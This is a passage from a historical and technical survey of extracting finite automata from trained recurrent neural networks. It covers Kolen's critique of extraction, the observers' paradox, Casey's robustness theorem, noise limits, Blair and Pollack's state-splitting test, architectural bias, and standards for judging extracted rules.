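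Omlin and Giles made a more practical complaint, that neither Zeng and colleagues nor Das and Mozer had addressed training performance. An automaton that an ordinary network learns easily might be harder to learn with either method. The criticism is fair to Das and Mozer, who left failed runs out of their comparison, but somewhat unfair to Zeng and colleagues, whose conference paper did report the extra 30 per cent, though only for small automata. Omlin and Giles's own construction also leaves the question of training open. In an earlier version of their report, they describe the result as only a proof of existence and do not claim that a network could learn such weights.

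## 1993 to 1995: Kolen and Pollack's case against extraction

Omlin and Giles proved that a network of continuous units can imitate a finite automaton on strings of any length, but their proof does not show that training produces such networks. John Kolen of Ohio State University thought that researchers who extracted automata had assumed that training does this. In *Fool's Gold*, he gave two reasons why the methods of Cleeremans, Giles, Watrous and others could find a finite-state machine in a network that does not behave like one. First, hidden states that are close together may lead to different outputs later. Second, the kind of machine an observer infers depends on how the observer measures the system, an argument Kolen developed with his colleague Jordan Pollack.

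### Close together but not equivalent

Kolen starts from the textbook definition of equivalent states, which compares their outputs for all future inputs. Clustering and grids instead group hidden states by their positions at a single moment. This would do little harm if nearby states always stayed close together, but in some systems they move apart exponentially fast, even though all the states remain within a bounded set called an attractor. This property, called sensitivity to initial conditions, is a standard mark of chaos.

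Kolen demonstrated it using a network with three state units, whose activations range from −1 to 1. The network outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started the network from 1,000 points within a radius of 0.01 and followed their trajectories.

| Step | The 1,000 points | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a small ball | all A |
| 1 | a ball stretched in one direction | all B |
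| 7 | on both sides of the output boundary for the first time | A and B |
| 10 | no longer recognizable as a ball | all A |
| 17 | starting to spread out over a sheet | A and B |
| 50 | spread over the whole attractor | A and B |

An analyst who assigned the whole starting ball to one region would treat all 1,000 points as one state, even though their outputs differ within seven steps. The outputs agree again at step ten, so checking only that step would miss the difference.

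A simpler system shows the same effect and can be worked out by hand. It doubles a number x between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part, written x → 2x mod 1. We record 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The table compares two starting points that differ by 0.0001.

| Step | From 0.2 | Symbol | From 0.2001 | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2001 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2016 | 0 |
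| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2256 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4512 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9024 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8048 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6096 | 1 |

The difference doubles at every step, and the symbols first disagree at step twelve. The symbols are the binary digits of the starting point. Any two different starting points differ in some digit, so no two are equivalent, however close they are. By the textbook definition, this system has infinitely many states, none of which can be merged.

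### Why the machine looks nondeterministic

Suppose an observer of the doubling system records only which half of the interval x is in. The value 0.2 goes to 0.4, which is still in the lower half, but 0.3 goes to 0.6, which is in the upper half. The lower half can therefore lead to either half, and nothing in the record explains the difference. A machine built from this record is nondeterministic, because one state has two successors on the same input, even though the system is deterministic. Kolen drew the same map divided into thirds, and each region again has two successors.

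Smaller regions do not solve the problem. Each step stretches a region to twice its width, so it always covers two regions of the original size. With regions of width 1/2ᵏ, the current region determines the next k symbols but none after them. Halving the width therefore makes only one more symbol predictable, and a grid a thousand times finer adds only about ten. Kolen also warned that distinguishing a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many is very difficult and probably intractable.

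Whether the analyst notices the problem depends on the extraction method. Watrous and Kuhn compared all the recorded transitions, so they would find the conflict if their recordings were long enough. Dynamic state partitioning keeps only one vector per region, so it always returns a deterministic machine. Starting from 0.2001 with q = 4, the search passes through 0.4002, 0.8004 and 0.6008, then stops at 0.2016, which is back in the first region. The result is a ring of four states that produces 0011 repeatedly, and its output is first wrong at step twelve.

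The search returns the same ring with q = 10 and q = 100. Giles and colleagues had considered a machine a good candidate if it recurred at several quantization levels, and the ring meets that standard. It is also small and deterministic, and it fits every symbol in a short record. Only a much finer grid, such as q = 1,000, separates 0.2001 from 0.2016 and keeps the search from closing the ring at that point.

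### Does this happen in trained networks?

Kolen's network is weak evidence about the networks that other researchers had studied. He specified its weights himself, and it took no input, so it could not recognize a language. It proves that a small recurrent network can be sensitive to initial conditions, but does not show how often training produces such a network. *Fool's Gold* does not report a direct test, which would start a trained network from two nearby hidden states, give it the same string from both, and measure the distance between the two states after each symbol.

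In some networks the distance between nearby states shrinks. In the network that Omlin and Giles built from an automaton with a rule strength of 10, a small deviation from a settled high activation falls to about 7 per cent of its size at the next step. Closeness is then a good sign that two states are equivalent, because the network removes small differences before they can affect the output.

Kolen recommended treating recurrent networks as nonlinear versions of iterated function systems, in which each input symbol selects a map to apply to the current state. These systems need not be sensitive either. Suppose the symbol 0 changes the hidden state from h to h/2, and the symbol 1 changes it to h/2 + 1/2. This is the doubling map run backwards. Each symbol becomes the first binary digit of the new state and moves the older digits one place to the right, which halves the distance between any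 two states. If an analyst divides the interval into regions of width 1/2ᵏ, each region holds the states with the same last k symbols. The current region and the next symbol determine the next region, so the extracted machine is deterministic. If the network accepts when h is at least 0.5, its answer depends only on the last symbol, and minimization leaves two states.

With maps to h/3 and h/3 + 2/3, the hidden states gather on a fractal, a set with gaps at every scale, but distances still shrink at every step. A fractal pattern in a trained network's hidden states therefore does not prove sensitivity. Analysts had found such patterns in networks like those Pollack trained on labelled strings in *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* (1991). Pollack found that a small change to a weight during training could cause a bifurcation, an abrupt change in the network's long-run behaviour. This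 makes it risky to assume that all trained networks have the same kind of dynamics, even if most are not chaotic.

Kolen's general point also holds without chaos. In the one-unit network that accepts up to 25 1s, the states 0.88 and 0.79 lie in the same interval when q = 2. After sixteen more 1s, the network rejects if it started from 0.79 but not if it started from 0.88, so the states are not equivalent. This network is not chaotic, since repeated 1s take it from either state to about 0.04. Zeng and colleagues saw clusters dissolve after about 15 symbols. Their result is better evidence against the extraction methods than Kolen's network, because their networks were trained on the languages in question.

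Kolen accepted clustering for feedforward networks, reasoning that each layer keeps neighbouring points together. A single step of a recurrent network is just as continuous as a layer, but a recurrent network repeats the step many more times. If each layer or step doubled the distance between two points, three layers would multiply it by eight, while thirty steps, one per input symbol, would multiply it by about a billion, unless the points spread over the whole attractor first.

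Any network running on a digital computer has finitely many hidden states and is therefore a finite automaton, but that automaton can be too large to explain anything. If the computer stores each of three activations in 64 bits, the network can have up to 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, states. Extraction is useful only if a small automaton gives the same answers as the network. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, later proved that a network which carries out an automaton's computation reliably despite noise must keep the automaton's states in separate regions. Others devised an empirical test of whether a trained network's language is regular.

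### The observers' paradox

The second argument grew out of a failed project. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack (1993) report that they had hoped to match the dynamics of recurrent networks to the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the machine needed to recognize them. A regular language needs only a finite automaton. A context-free language may also need a stack, an unlimited memory where the machine can add or remove symbols only at the top. A context-sensitive language may need a tape as long as the input, which the machine can reread and rewrite. After many attempts, Kolen and Pollack concluded that they had been wrong to assume that a physical system has a computational complexity of its own.

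Kolen and Pollack distinguish a system's class in this hierarchy from its number of states. An observer can easily change the number of states by looking more closely. A rock never seems to change state, but at the level of atoms it passes through a vast number of states. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that any open physical system can be interpreted as any finite automaton, and John Searle had claimed that the wall behind him must be running the word processor WordStar, if one could pick out the right bits. Kolen and Pollack wanted to know whether an observer could change a system's class as well as its number of states.

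Their example is a point that moves around a circle at constant speed, like a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. The observer divides the circle in half, checks the point's position at regular intervals, and writes *r* if it is in the right half and *l* if it is in the left. The observer then cuts the record into "sentences", each a run of *r*s followed by a run of *l*s.

Suppose the point turns 54 degrees between observations, the right half runs from 0 to 180 degrees, and the first observation is at 1 degree. The record is then

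rrrrlll rrrllll rrrlll

and after these twenty symbols it repeats. The point spends equal time in each half, so the two runs in a sentence can differ in length by at most one. A given speed produces at most three different sentences, although their order depends on the speed and the starting angle. A slower point produces longer runs.

Kolen and Pollack then pool the sentences from points that rotate at many different speeds, much as one might work out the English language from the speech of many individuals. The result is the language

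{ rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹, rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ : n > 0 }

where rⁿ means n *r*s in a row. A machine with a stack can recognize this language by adding a symbol for each *r*, removing one for each *l*, and allowing a difference of one at the end. A finite automaton cannot, because n has no limit. The language is therefore context-free but not regular.

Next, the observer divides the same circle into three regions, *r*, *c* and *l*. The sentences now have the form rⁿcᵐlᵏ, where no two of the three numbers differ by more than one, and each speed allows up to seven sentences. A stack is no longer enough, because the machine has to remove the symbols it stored to compare the *c*s with the *r*s, which leaves no record of the number to compare with the *l*s. The pooled language is context-sensitive but not context-free. The system seems to have moved up a class even though only the number of regions changed.

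Kolen and Pollack correctly conclude that the three-region language is not context-free, but their reason is not sufficient. They argue that the language is a finite union of languages that are not context-free, but such a union can still be context-free. For example, some languages are not context-free and neither are their complements, yet the union of each such pair is the set of all strings, which is regular and therefore context-free. The standard proof uses the pumping lemma, by which any long enough string in a context-free language contains one or two short pieces that can be repeated together without leaving the language. In a long string with equal runs, those pieces lie within at most two neighbouring runs. Repeating them many times lengthens one or two runs and leaves at least one unchanged, so the lengths eventually differ by more than the language allows.

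How the observer divides the record into sentences can also change the language's class. If each sentence in the two-region record consists of a run of *r*s, a run of *l*s and another run of *r*s, the machine must compare three lengths, and the language is again context-sensitive.

### What the rotator proves

The languages come from a population of rotators. A single rotator, a point moving at constant speed, produces at most three sentences with two regions and at most seven with three. Any finite set of strings is regular, so each rotator's language is regular in both cases. The change from context-free to context-sensitive appears only when the observer combines infinitely many speeds into one language, a step that has no obvious counterpart when an analyst studies one trained network.

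Kolen and Pollack partly answer this objection with a single rotator whose speed varies. The system smooths the irregular output of a chaotic subsystem and uses it to change the speed slowly. Each half-turn then takes nearly the same time as the next, but over a long period the rotator passes through many speeds. When they plotted the length of each run of *r*s against the length of the following run of *l*s, the points lay along a diagonal, with runs of up to several hundred symbols. With three regions, they found a diagonal in three dimensions.

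The plots show that one deterministic system can imitate the population. They are weaker evidence of which class its language belongs to, since any finite record fits some regular language. The full language could be infinite only if the speed came arbitrarily close to zero, because a lower limit above zero would give the runs a maximum length.

Kolen and Pollack also reject the suggestion that the rotator's speed and current angle form a stack, because a stack can add and remove arbitrary symbols and the rotator cannot. Their simpler explanation for the matching run lengths is that the point covers equal angles in equal times. Their argument is persuasive, and it is a good reason for caution when looking for a stack inside a network whose outputs have a context-free pattern.

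Kolen and Pollack conclude that computational complexity emerges from both the physical system and the measurement, and cannot be an objective property of the system. A more modest conclusion seems better supported, that a computational description is incomplete until the observer states the measurement. Once the observer fixes the regions, the sampling rate and the definition of a sentence, the language is fixed too, and another observer can check it. The two- and three-region descriptions do not contradict each other. Replacing every *c* in the three-region record with *r* gives sentences with about twice as many *r*s as *l*s, and their pooled language is context-free.

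For a network trained to classify strings, the task fixes much of how the network is measured, including the input symbols, the output unit and usually the threshold. Together with the starting state, these determine exactly which strings the network accepts. They also determine which hidden states are equivalent, so the analyst cannot make two inequivalent states equivalent by choosing a different grid. Kolen's first argument depends on this, because his objection is that the extracted regions group states whose future outputs differ. That objection would fail if every description were equally arbitrary, since no grouping would be more correct than another.

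The measurement depends more on the researcher's choices when the network predicts the next symbol. Cleeremans and colleagues counted a letter as predicted if its activation was above 0.3, and another threshold could have given a different set of accepted strings. Describing the internal states involves even more choices, because a cluster tree can be cut at many heights and a grid can have any number of intervals. Several internal machines can then fit the same outputs, a problem that also arose later with modern methods for explaining neural networks.

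In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen draws the stronger conclusion that "the researcher's bias" makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton. This is hard to reconcile with the ten-state automaton that Giles and colleagues recovered without having seen it, because they could not have supplied its transitions by choosing q and a selection rule. Kolen's criticism does hold against the further claim that the networks will follow the automaton on every string.

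### Discarding the network

Kolen accepts extraction when the goal is to obtain an automaton, because the analyst then discards the network and its actual dynamics may not matter to the final product. He compares this use of a network to methods for linear programming, the problem of finding the best point in a region with flat sides. Some methods move along the region's edges, while others reach the same solution through its interior. Similarly, traditional programs for learning automata, such as Tomita's, move from one automaton to another, while training moves through networks that may have several finite-state interpretations or none that fits exactly.

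The concession covers much of what Giles and colleagues wanted, but it does not cover using the automaton to explain the network or predict its errors.

In his comments on Zeng and colleagues, Kolen also questioned whether their engineering was necessary, since tractable algorithms for learning regular languages already existed. He cited one by Dana Angluin. But Angluin's algorithm relies on a teacher to classify strings it selects and to check whether its current automaton is correct. Zeng and colleagues had only a fixed set of labelled strings, so her algorithm does not make their networks redundant.

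### Replies in print

The rotator argument drew direct replies. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page for *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence, Volume 7* (1995), lists a 17-page article by Kolen and Pollack on the observers' paradox, followed by two short commentaries and a rejoinder. The title of French's three-page commentary, *Taking the paradox out of the observer's paradox* (1995), suggests that he did not accept that there was a paradox. Chris Fields wrote the other commentary, *Observables, measurements, and virtual machines*. He had already considered how measurement affects the description of a continuous system as an algorithm in *Consequences of nonclassical measurement for the algorithmic description of continuous dynamical systems*. Kolen and Pollack called their rejoinder *The paradox of observation and the observation of paradox*.

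Judging by their titles, these pieces are more about observation and physical systems in general than about extracting automata. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen thanks Lee Giles, one of the researchers whose work the paper criticizes, for suggestions. Giles continued to extract automata and published his larger study with Omlin in 1996.

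## 1994 to 2004: testing whether a network really behaves as a finite automaton

Kolen had shown that extraction can return a small automaton for a system that does not behave like one, but he had not shown which trained networks this applies to. Between 1994 and 2004, researchers found several ways to answer that question. Some proved what a network's state space must look like for it to carry out an automaton's computation despite noise. Alan Blair and Jordan Pollack devised a test of whether a small trained network recognizes a regular language. Others found that the hidden states of untrained networks also form clusters.

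### Casey's theorem

In 1996, Casey proved that a network that robustly performs a DFA's computation must organize its state space to match the minimal DFA. According to the survey entry *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network), each DFA state must have its own closed region of the state space. These regions do not overlap, and each contains at least a small ball of points. From every point in a region, the network gives the same outputs as the DFA does from the corresponding state.

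Let Xᵢ be the region for state qᵢ, and let f_a be the network's update on the symbol a. Whenever δ(qⱼ, a) = qᵢ, the network must satisfy

f_a(Xⱼ) ⊆ Xᵢ

so a takes every point of Xⱼ into Xᵢ. Dynamic state partitioning checks this for only one stored vector in each grid region.

"Robustly" means that the network answers correctly on every string even if noise moves its hidden state by up to some fixed distance η after each symbol. The noise can leave the network at any point within η of where the last step would have taken it, and the network must answer correctly from all of those points. If the noise ranges of two inequivalent states overlapped, the network would have to give two different answers to the same continuation from any point in the overlap. The ranges must therefore be separate, and a bounded state space has room for only finitely many. With one hidden unit and η = 0.05, the centres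 of the ranges must be more than 0.1 apart, so the network can distinguish at most ten states.

The theorem also supports extraction. Closed regions that do not overlap in a bounded space lie some minimum distance apart, so a grid cell whose diagonal is shorter than this distance cannot contain points from two regions. Blair and Pollack (1995) state in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* that the method of Giles and colleagues will then find the automaton if the resolution is fine enough. But the theorem does not give a resolution that works for every network. The one-unit network that accepts up to 25 1s is robust to very small noise, yet a grid with q = 2 gave the wrong automaton for it and q = 200 gave the right one.

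The word "robustly" excludes networks that depend on exact values. Suppose each 0 halves the hidden state and each 1 doubles it. If the state starts at 1, it returns to exactly 1 after equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so without noise the network can compare counts of any size, which no finite automaton can do. But the state is 0.031 after five 0s and 0.016 after six, and noise of 0.01 makes the ranges around these values overlap.

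Some networks that recognize regular languages also fail the condition. A unit might move to 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the first symbol, and then copy its own value at every step. It remembers the first symbol forever if there is no noise, but with any noise, small errors can add up until the value crosses 0.5. Casey's theorem therefore answers Kolen only for robust networks, and testing a network on short strings does not show whether it is robust.

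### More noise, fewer languages

Casey also concluded that networks with noise in their hidden states can perform only finite-state computations. His first proof was technically incorrect, and he repaired it in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved the same limit for a broader class of systems, which may give wrong answers with some probability. Even arbitrarily small noise reduces these systems to the power of finite automata. If the noise never exceeds some small bound, they can still recognize every regular language.

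Gaussian noise is unbounded, so very large errors are rare but always possible. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag studied recurrent networks with this noise in every unit. They counted a network as recognizing a language with reliability ε if it accepts every string in the language with probability at least 1/2 + ε and every other string with probability at most 1/2 − ε.

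No such network can recognize the strings that begin with 0, although a DFA can do so with only three states, but a network can recognize the strings that end with 0. In general, it can recognize a language only if, for some fixed r, the last r symbols decide whether a string belongs, apart from a finite number of short strings. Michael Rabin had called these languages definite and proved the corresponding result for certain probabilistic automata in 1963. *On probabilistic analog automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2003) generalized a result of Rabin's to automata with a general state space.

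A single unit shows the difference between bounded and Gaussian noise. In Omlin and Giles's construction, a self-feeding unit with a rule strength of 10 can store the first symbol as a high or low activation. With noise v, each step changes the activation x to σ(10x − 5 + v). If v always stays between −1.8 and 1.8, a high activation stays high forever. If v is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a single step has about a 4 in 10 million chance of pushing the activation from its settled value of 0.993 to below 0.5, and several smaller errors in a row can do the same. After enough symbols, the unit is about equally likely to be high or low, whatever the first symbol was.

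Maass and Sontag's proof works the same way for any number of units. Whatever state the network is in, the noise gives it some chance of landing in each part of a certain area at the next step. A fraction c of the next state's probability distribution therefore does not depend on the current state. If the network starts from two different states and reads the same r symbols, its two probabilities of acceptance differ by at most (1 − c)ʳ. Once this is less than 2ε, the network cannot reliably accept from one state and reject from the other, so symbols before the last r cannot affect its answer. With c = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, this happens after 69 symbols.

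None of the seven Tomita languages is definite. For example, a string of 1s belongs to the "no 000" language, but the same string with 000 in front does not, however many 1s the two share at the end. With Gaussian noise, no recurrent network can reliably recognize any of the seven on strings of every length. This includes the networks Omlin and Giles built from automata, because their proof assumes noise-free units.

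These limits matter less for a network on a digital computer, where rounding errors are small and bounded. They also concern strings of unlimited length. In the one-unit example, halving the standard deviation reduces the probability of a single jump to about 3 × 10⁻²³, so no practical test would reveal the failure.

### Splitting the state space by later outputs

Blair and Pollack wanted to find out whether a particular trained network recognizes a regular language. They used second-order networks with two state units, whose activations range from −1 to 1, and a separate output unit. Training adjusted 17 numbers, including the starting point. Their procedure is as follows:

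1. Find the set of points that the network can reach from its starting point by reading 0s and 1s.
2. Divide these points into an accept region and a reject region.
3. For each region and each symbol, find the region's pre-image, which is the set of points that the symbol sends into it.
4. Split the regions wherever a pre-image cuts through them, so that two points stay together only if each symbol sends them to the same region.
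5. Draw a machine with one state per region. Add an arrow from U to V for a symbol if the symbol sends at least one point of U into V.
6. Stop if no state has two arrows for the same symbol. Otherwise, return to step 3 with the new regions.

If Sᵢ is the collection of regions after i − 1 rounds of splitting, then

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ ∨ f₀⁻¹(Sᵢ) ∨ f₁⁻¹(Sᵢ)

where f₀⁻¹(Sᵢ) and f₁⁻¹(Sᵢ) contain the pre-images under 0 and 1, and ∨ means keeping every overlap that contains at least one point.

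For a network that has learned "no 000", the accept region at first contains the points for states A, B and C, and the reject region contains those for D. The first split separates C from A and B, because a 0 sends C's points into the reject region but keeps A's and B's in the accept region. The next split separates A from B, because a 0 sends B's points, but not A's, into C's new region. The machine now has four states and is deterministic.

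Two points share a region of Sᵢ only if the network produces the same outputs from both on every continuation of up to i − 1 symbols. The procedure therefore groups hidden states by their later outputs rather than by distance, as the textbook definition of equivalence requires, and the analyst does not choose the region boundaries.

If the machine becomes deterministic, it accepts exactly the strings the network accepts. Both start in the same region. Whenever a symbol takes the network from one region to another, the machine has a transition for that move and no other transition from that region for that symbol, so it makes the same move. Both therefore end the string in the same region, which lies entirely on the accept side or entirely on the reject side. If the network's language is not regular, no finite machine can match it, so the splitting never ends.

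DFA minimization uses the same splitting, except that here it starts from infinitely many points. Blair and Pollack also compare their method to the epsilon-machines that James Crutchfield and Karl Young used in 1990 to analyse hand-built dynamical systems. An epsilon-machine treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions about the future. Epsilon is the precision of the observer's measurements. Crutchfield and Young's predictions are probabilities, whereas Blair and Pollack's networks give a definite answer for each continuation.

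### The test at two resolutions

A computer cannot split an infinite set of points exactly, so Blair and Pollack replaced the state space with a lattice of 200 × 200 points and rounded each new hidden state to the nearest one. They then repeated the analysis with 500 × 500 points. The splitting always ends on a lattice, so even a non-regular network produces a finite machine. As the lattice becomes finer, the machine's size should settle if the network's language is regular and keep growing if it is not.

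They trained one network for each Tomita language on Tomita's own strings, leaving out the empty string. Every network in the table had learned its training strings.

| Language | Passes through the training data | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | States in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
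| 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

The networks for languages 1 and 5 appeared regular as soon as they had learned their strings, and those for languages 4 and 6 became regular with more training. The other three stayed non-regular even after 10,000 passes.

Blair and Pollack traced the change in the network for language 4 to a single pass. The finer lattice gave a machine with 2,564 states after pass 371 and Tomita's four-state automaton after pass 372, though the weights had moved by only 0.004 in total. The network had already learned the training strings before this pass, so its training score could not have shown the change.

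A tiny change in the weights can have this effect if it creates or removes a fixed point. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 1995 technical report by Peter Tiňo and colleagues, describes the saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable fixed point appear together, as the most typical way for a new fixed point to arise. In the one-unit network, this bifurcation occurs at an offset of about 3.415, between the stable version (3.40) and the one that drifts (3.45).

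The hidden states for language 5 looked scattered, with no obvious clusters, but the finer lattice gave a machine with seven states. An analyst looking for clusters would probably have missed this machine. The splitting separates two points only if some continuation leads to different answers, so the seven-state machine is already minimal. A network that had learned language 5 exactly would have given four states. If the lattice result is right, this network had learned a different regular language that fits the same training strings.

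No finite machine describes a non-regular network completely, but finite machines can still establish some of its behavior on strings of every length. In an early machine for the language 2 network, every path that ends with a 1 leads to a reject state, so the network must reject every string that ends in 1. The next machine shows that the network accepts 10, 1010 and all longer repetitions of 10, and that it rejects every string ending in 110.

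Blair and Pollack suggest that small networks fit sparse data more easily with a non-regular language than with the regular one a person would expect. Tomita's set for language 2 has 15 strings, fewer than the network's 17 trainable parameters. They add that larger training sets might prevent this. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the networks of Giles and colleagues, who used 1,000 strings for their ten-state language.

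They also argue that the network and the automaton should be treated more equally, since 17 numbers describe a language about as compactly as a small automaton does. But this depends on how many digits each number needs. For language 4, a shift of 0.004 separated a regular network from an apparently non-regular one, so rounding the weights to two decimal places could have changed the result.

Blair and Pollack call the test strong empirical evidence but not a formal proof. For language 5, the two resolutions gave different machines, and a third might have given another. Rounding can also hide slow drift, as coarse grids did for the one-unit network. With an offset of 3.416, that network's activation falls by as little as 0.00015 per symbol. On either lattice it would round back to the same point and appear stable, although the network starts to reject after about 190 symbols. Blair and Pollack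 also do not claim that the method is efficient for larger networks. Ten units with 200 values each would give a lattice of about 10²³ points.

### Clusters without training

The network for language 5 behaved like an automaton without forming visible clusters, but even random networks can have clear clusters. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) gave a two-unit simple recurrent network random weights and ran it on all strings of the Reber grammar with up to eight letters. The hidden states grouped by the last letter and, within each group, by the letter before it. In this grammar, the last two letters always identify the current node, so an analyst could mistake these groups for states that the network had learned. Kolen got similar results with a random second-order network. He concluded that training mainly adjusts how the output units use clusters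 that already exist.

His result is a good reason not to treat clusters alone as evidence of learning, but it does not explain everything Cleeremans and colleagues found. In Kolen's tree, strings ending in TS and XS lie on neighbouring branches because both end in S, although TS leads to node 1 and XS to node 5. The hidden states of the trained three-unit network grouped by node instead. Recency would not produce this grouping, so it more likely came from training. The trained 15-unit network, in which the states for several nodes split by letter, looked more like Kolen's.

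Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain why the clusters appear. Researchers usually start training with small weights, which makes each symbol's update a contraction. This means that it multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most some constant C below 1. If two prefixes end in the same k symbols, their hidden states u and v satisfy

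|u − v| ≤ Cᵏ √N

because no two points in the cube are more than √N apart. With 16 units and C = 0.5, prefixes that share their last ten symbols lie within 0.004 of each other. The weights do not have to be tiny, because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4. Kolen drew his from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which usually still gives a contraction with two units.

Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater had named this tendency "architectural bias" in 1999. To measure how useful it is, Tiňo and colleagues ran a training sequence through a network with 16 hidden units, grouped the hidden states into clusters with k-means, and counted how often each symbol followed each cluster. They then predicted a test sequence from these frequencies instead of the network's outputs. The network still computed each new hidden state, so the method did not have to assume that all states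 in a cluster move to the same next cluster.

They compared these predictions with those of a variable-memory Markov model, which uses the last few symbols and looks further back only where this improves its predictions. One test sequence recorded changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, using four symbols for large and small rises and falls. The other consisted of nested strings such as 1243, in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, with the matching symbols in reverse order. The score is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for giving all four symbols equal probability.

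| Predictor | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-memory Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Outputs of trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser sequence, clusters from untrained networks beat the Markov model and came close to the trained networks, improving on equal probabilities by 0.83 compared with 0.86. Training mattered more for the nested strings, where it lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.52 (lower is better). The best possible score was 0.477, because the point where the first half of a string ends cannot be predicted.

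Tiňo and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a trained network with two baselines, a variable-memory Markov model and the clusters from the same network before training. Without these baselines, an analyst could attribute nearly all the structure in the laser networks to training, although most of it was there from the start. Researchers who later trained probes on hidden states needed similar baselines.

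Fractal patterns in hidden states need the same check. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo and Hammer, 2003) proved that hidden states form fractal clusters in networks with small initial weights when a finite-state source generates the input. Bounds on the clusters' dimension depend on the network's parameters and on the source's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its symbols are. *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections* (Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén) found the same preference for recent symbols in networks that learn without labels.

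How much an untrained network can imitate depends on the language. If every update is a contraction, symbols from long ago have almost no effect on the hidden state, so the network can recognize only definite languages unless its output responds to ever smaller differences. In the Reber grammar, the last two letters are enough to identify the node, so it is easy to mistake a trace of recent letters for learned states. No fixed number of recent symbols is enough for any of the Tomita languages, so a correct automaton for one of them is stronger evidence than a cluster tree for the Reber grammar that training changed how the network uses its memory.

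## 1995 to 2006: standards for extracted rules and automatic refinement of the partition

By the mid-1990s, researchers had several ways to extract an automaton from a trained network but no common standard for judging the result. *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed such a standard. In *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Jacobsson (2006) found that extraction from recurrent networks had progressed little since the first algorithm. He then introduced an algorithm that refines its partition of the state space wherever the extracted machine cannot predict what the network does next.

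### Four standards that conflict

Andrews and his co-authors judged a set of rules by four qualities: accuracy on new examples, fidelity to the network, consistency (different networks trained on the same task yield equivalent rules), and comprehensibility (the rules are few and readable).

They also classified methods by how much of the network's internals they use. A decompositional method derives rules for each unit and then combines them, while a pedagogical method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Methods based on grids or clusters fit neither description, because they use the hidden state as a whole and ignore what individual units do. Tickle and colleagues added a "compositional" category for them in 1998. By Jacobsson's count, all but one of the methods for recurrent networks belong to it.

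The one-unit networks described earlier show how the four standards can conflict. Both networks should accept any number of 1s. One drifts and rejects strings longer than 25, while the other, with a slightly different offset, accepts them all. The table shows how the machines extracted with a coarse grid (q = 2) and a fine grid (q = 200) score on the fifty strings of one to fifty 1s.

| Network | Grid | States after minimization | Accuracy | Fidelity |
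|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | coarse | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Drifting | fine | 27 | 50% | 100% |
| Stable | either | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The coarse grid does better on accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. But it yields the same machine for both networks only because it is too coarse to capture the difference between them. High consistency can therefore be a sign that a method is insensitive to differences between networks.

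Consistency can also fail within a single network, because the algorithm Omlin and Giles used can extract a different automaton at each quantization level.

Jacobsson, like Zhou, argued that the right standard depends on the purpose. He preferred fidelity for explaining or debugging a network, and compared a method that aims for accuracy to a medical instrument that describes the patient as if they were completely healthy.

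### The state of the field in 2005

Jacobsson first published his review in the journal *Neural Computation* in 2005, and the first part of his thesis repeats it in very similar form. He found that the methods had four steps in common:

1. Divide the state space into a finite number of regions.
2. Feed inputs to the network and record the regions and outputs that result.
3. Build a machine from the recorded transitions.
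4. Minimize the machine.

He counted eight techniques for the first step, including grids, k-means, self-organizing maps and hierarchical clustering. No study had compared them as tools for extraction.

For the second step, researchers either searched or sampled the hidden states. A search, such as dynamic state partitioning, always gives a deterministic machine with no missing transitions. But the computation grows quickly with the number of symbols, and the search may explore hidden states that never occur when the network does its task. Sampling avoids such states by running the network only on strings from the task. The machine may then lack some transitions, and two hidden states in the same region may go to different regions on the same symbol.

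Researchers had dealt with such conflicts in different ways. Schellhammer and colleagues (1998), whose network predicted natural language, kept only the most frequent of the conflicting transitions and sent all missing transitions to an extra "rescue state". Tiňo and Vojtek (1998) kept the conflicting transitions and assigned them probabilities, but their machines did not include the network's outputs.

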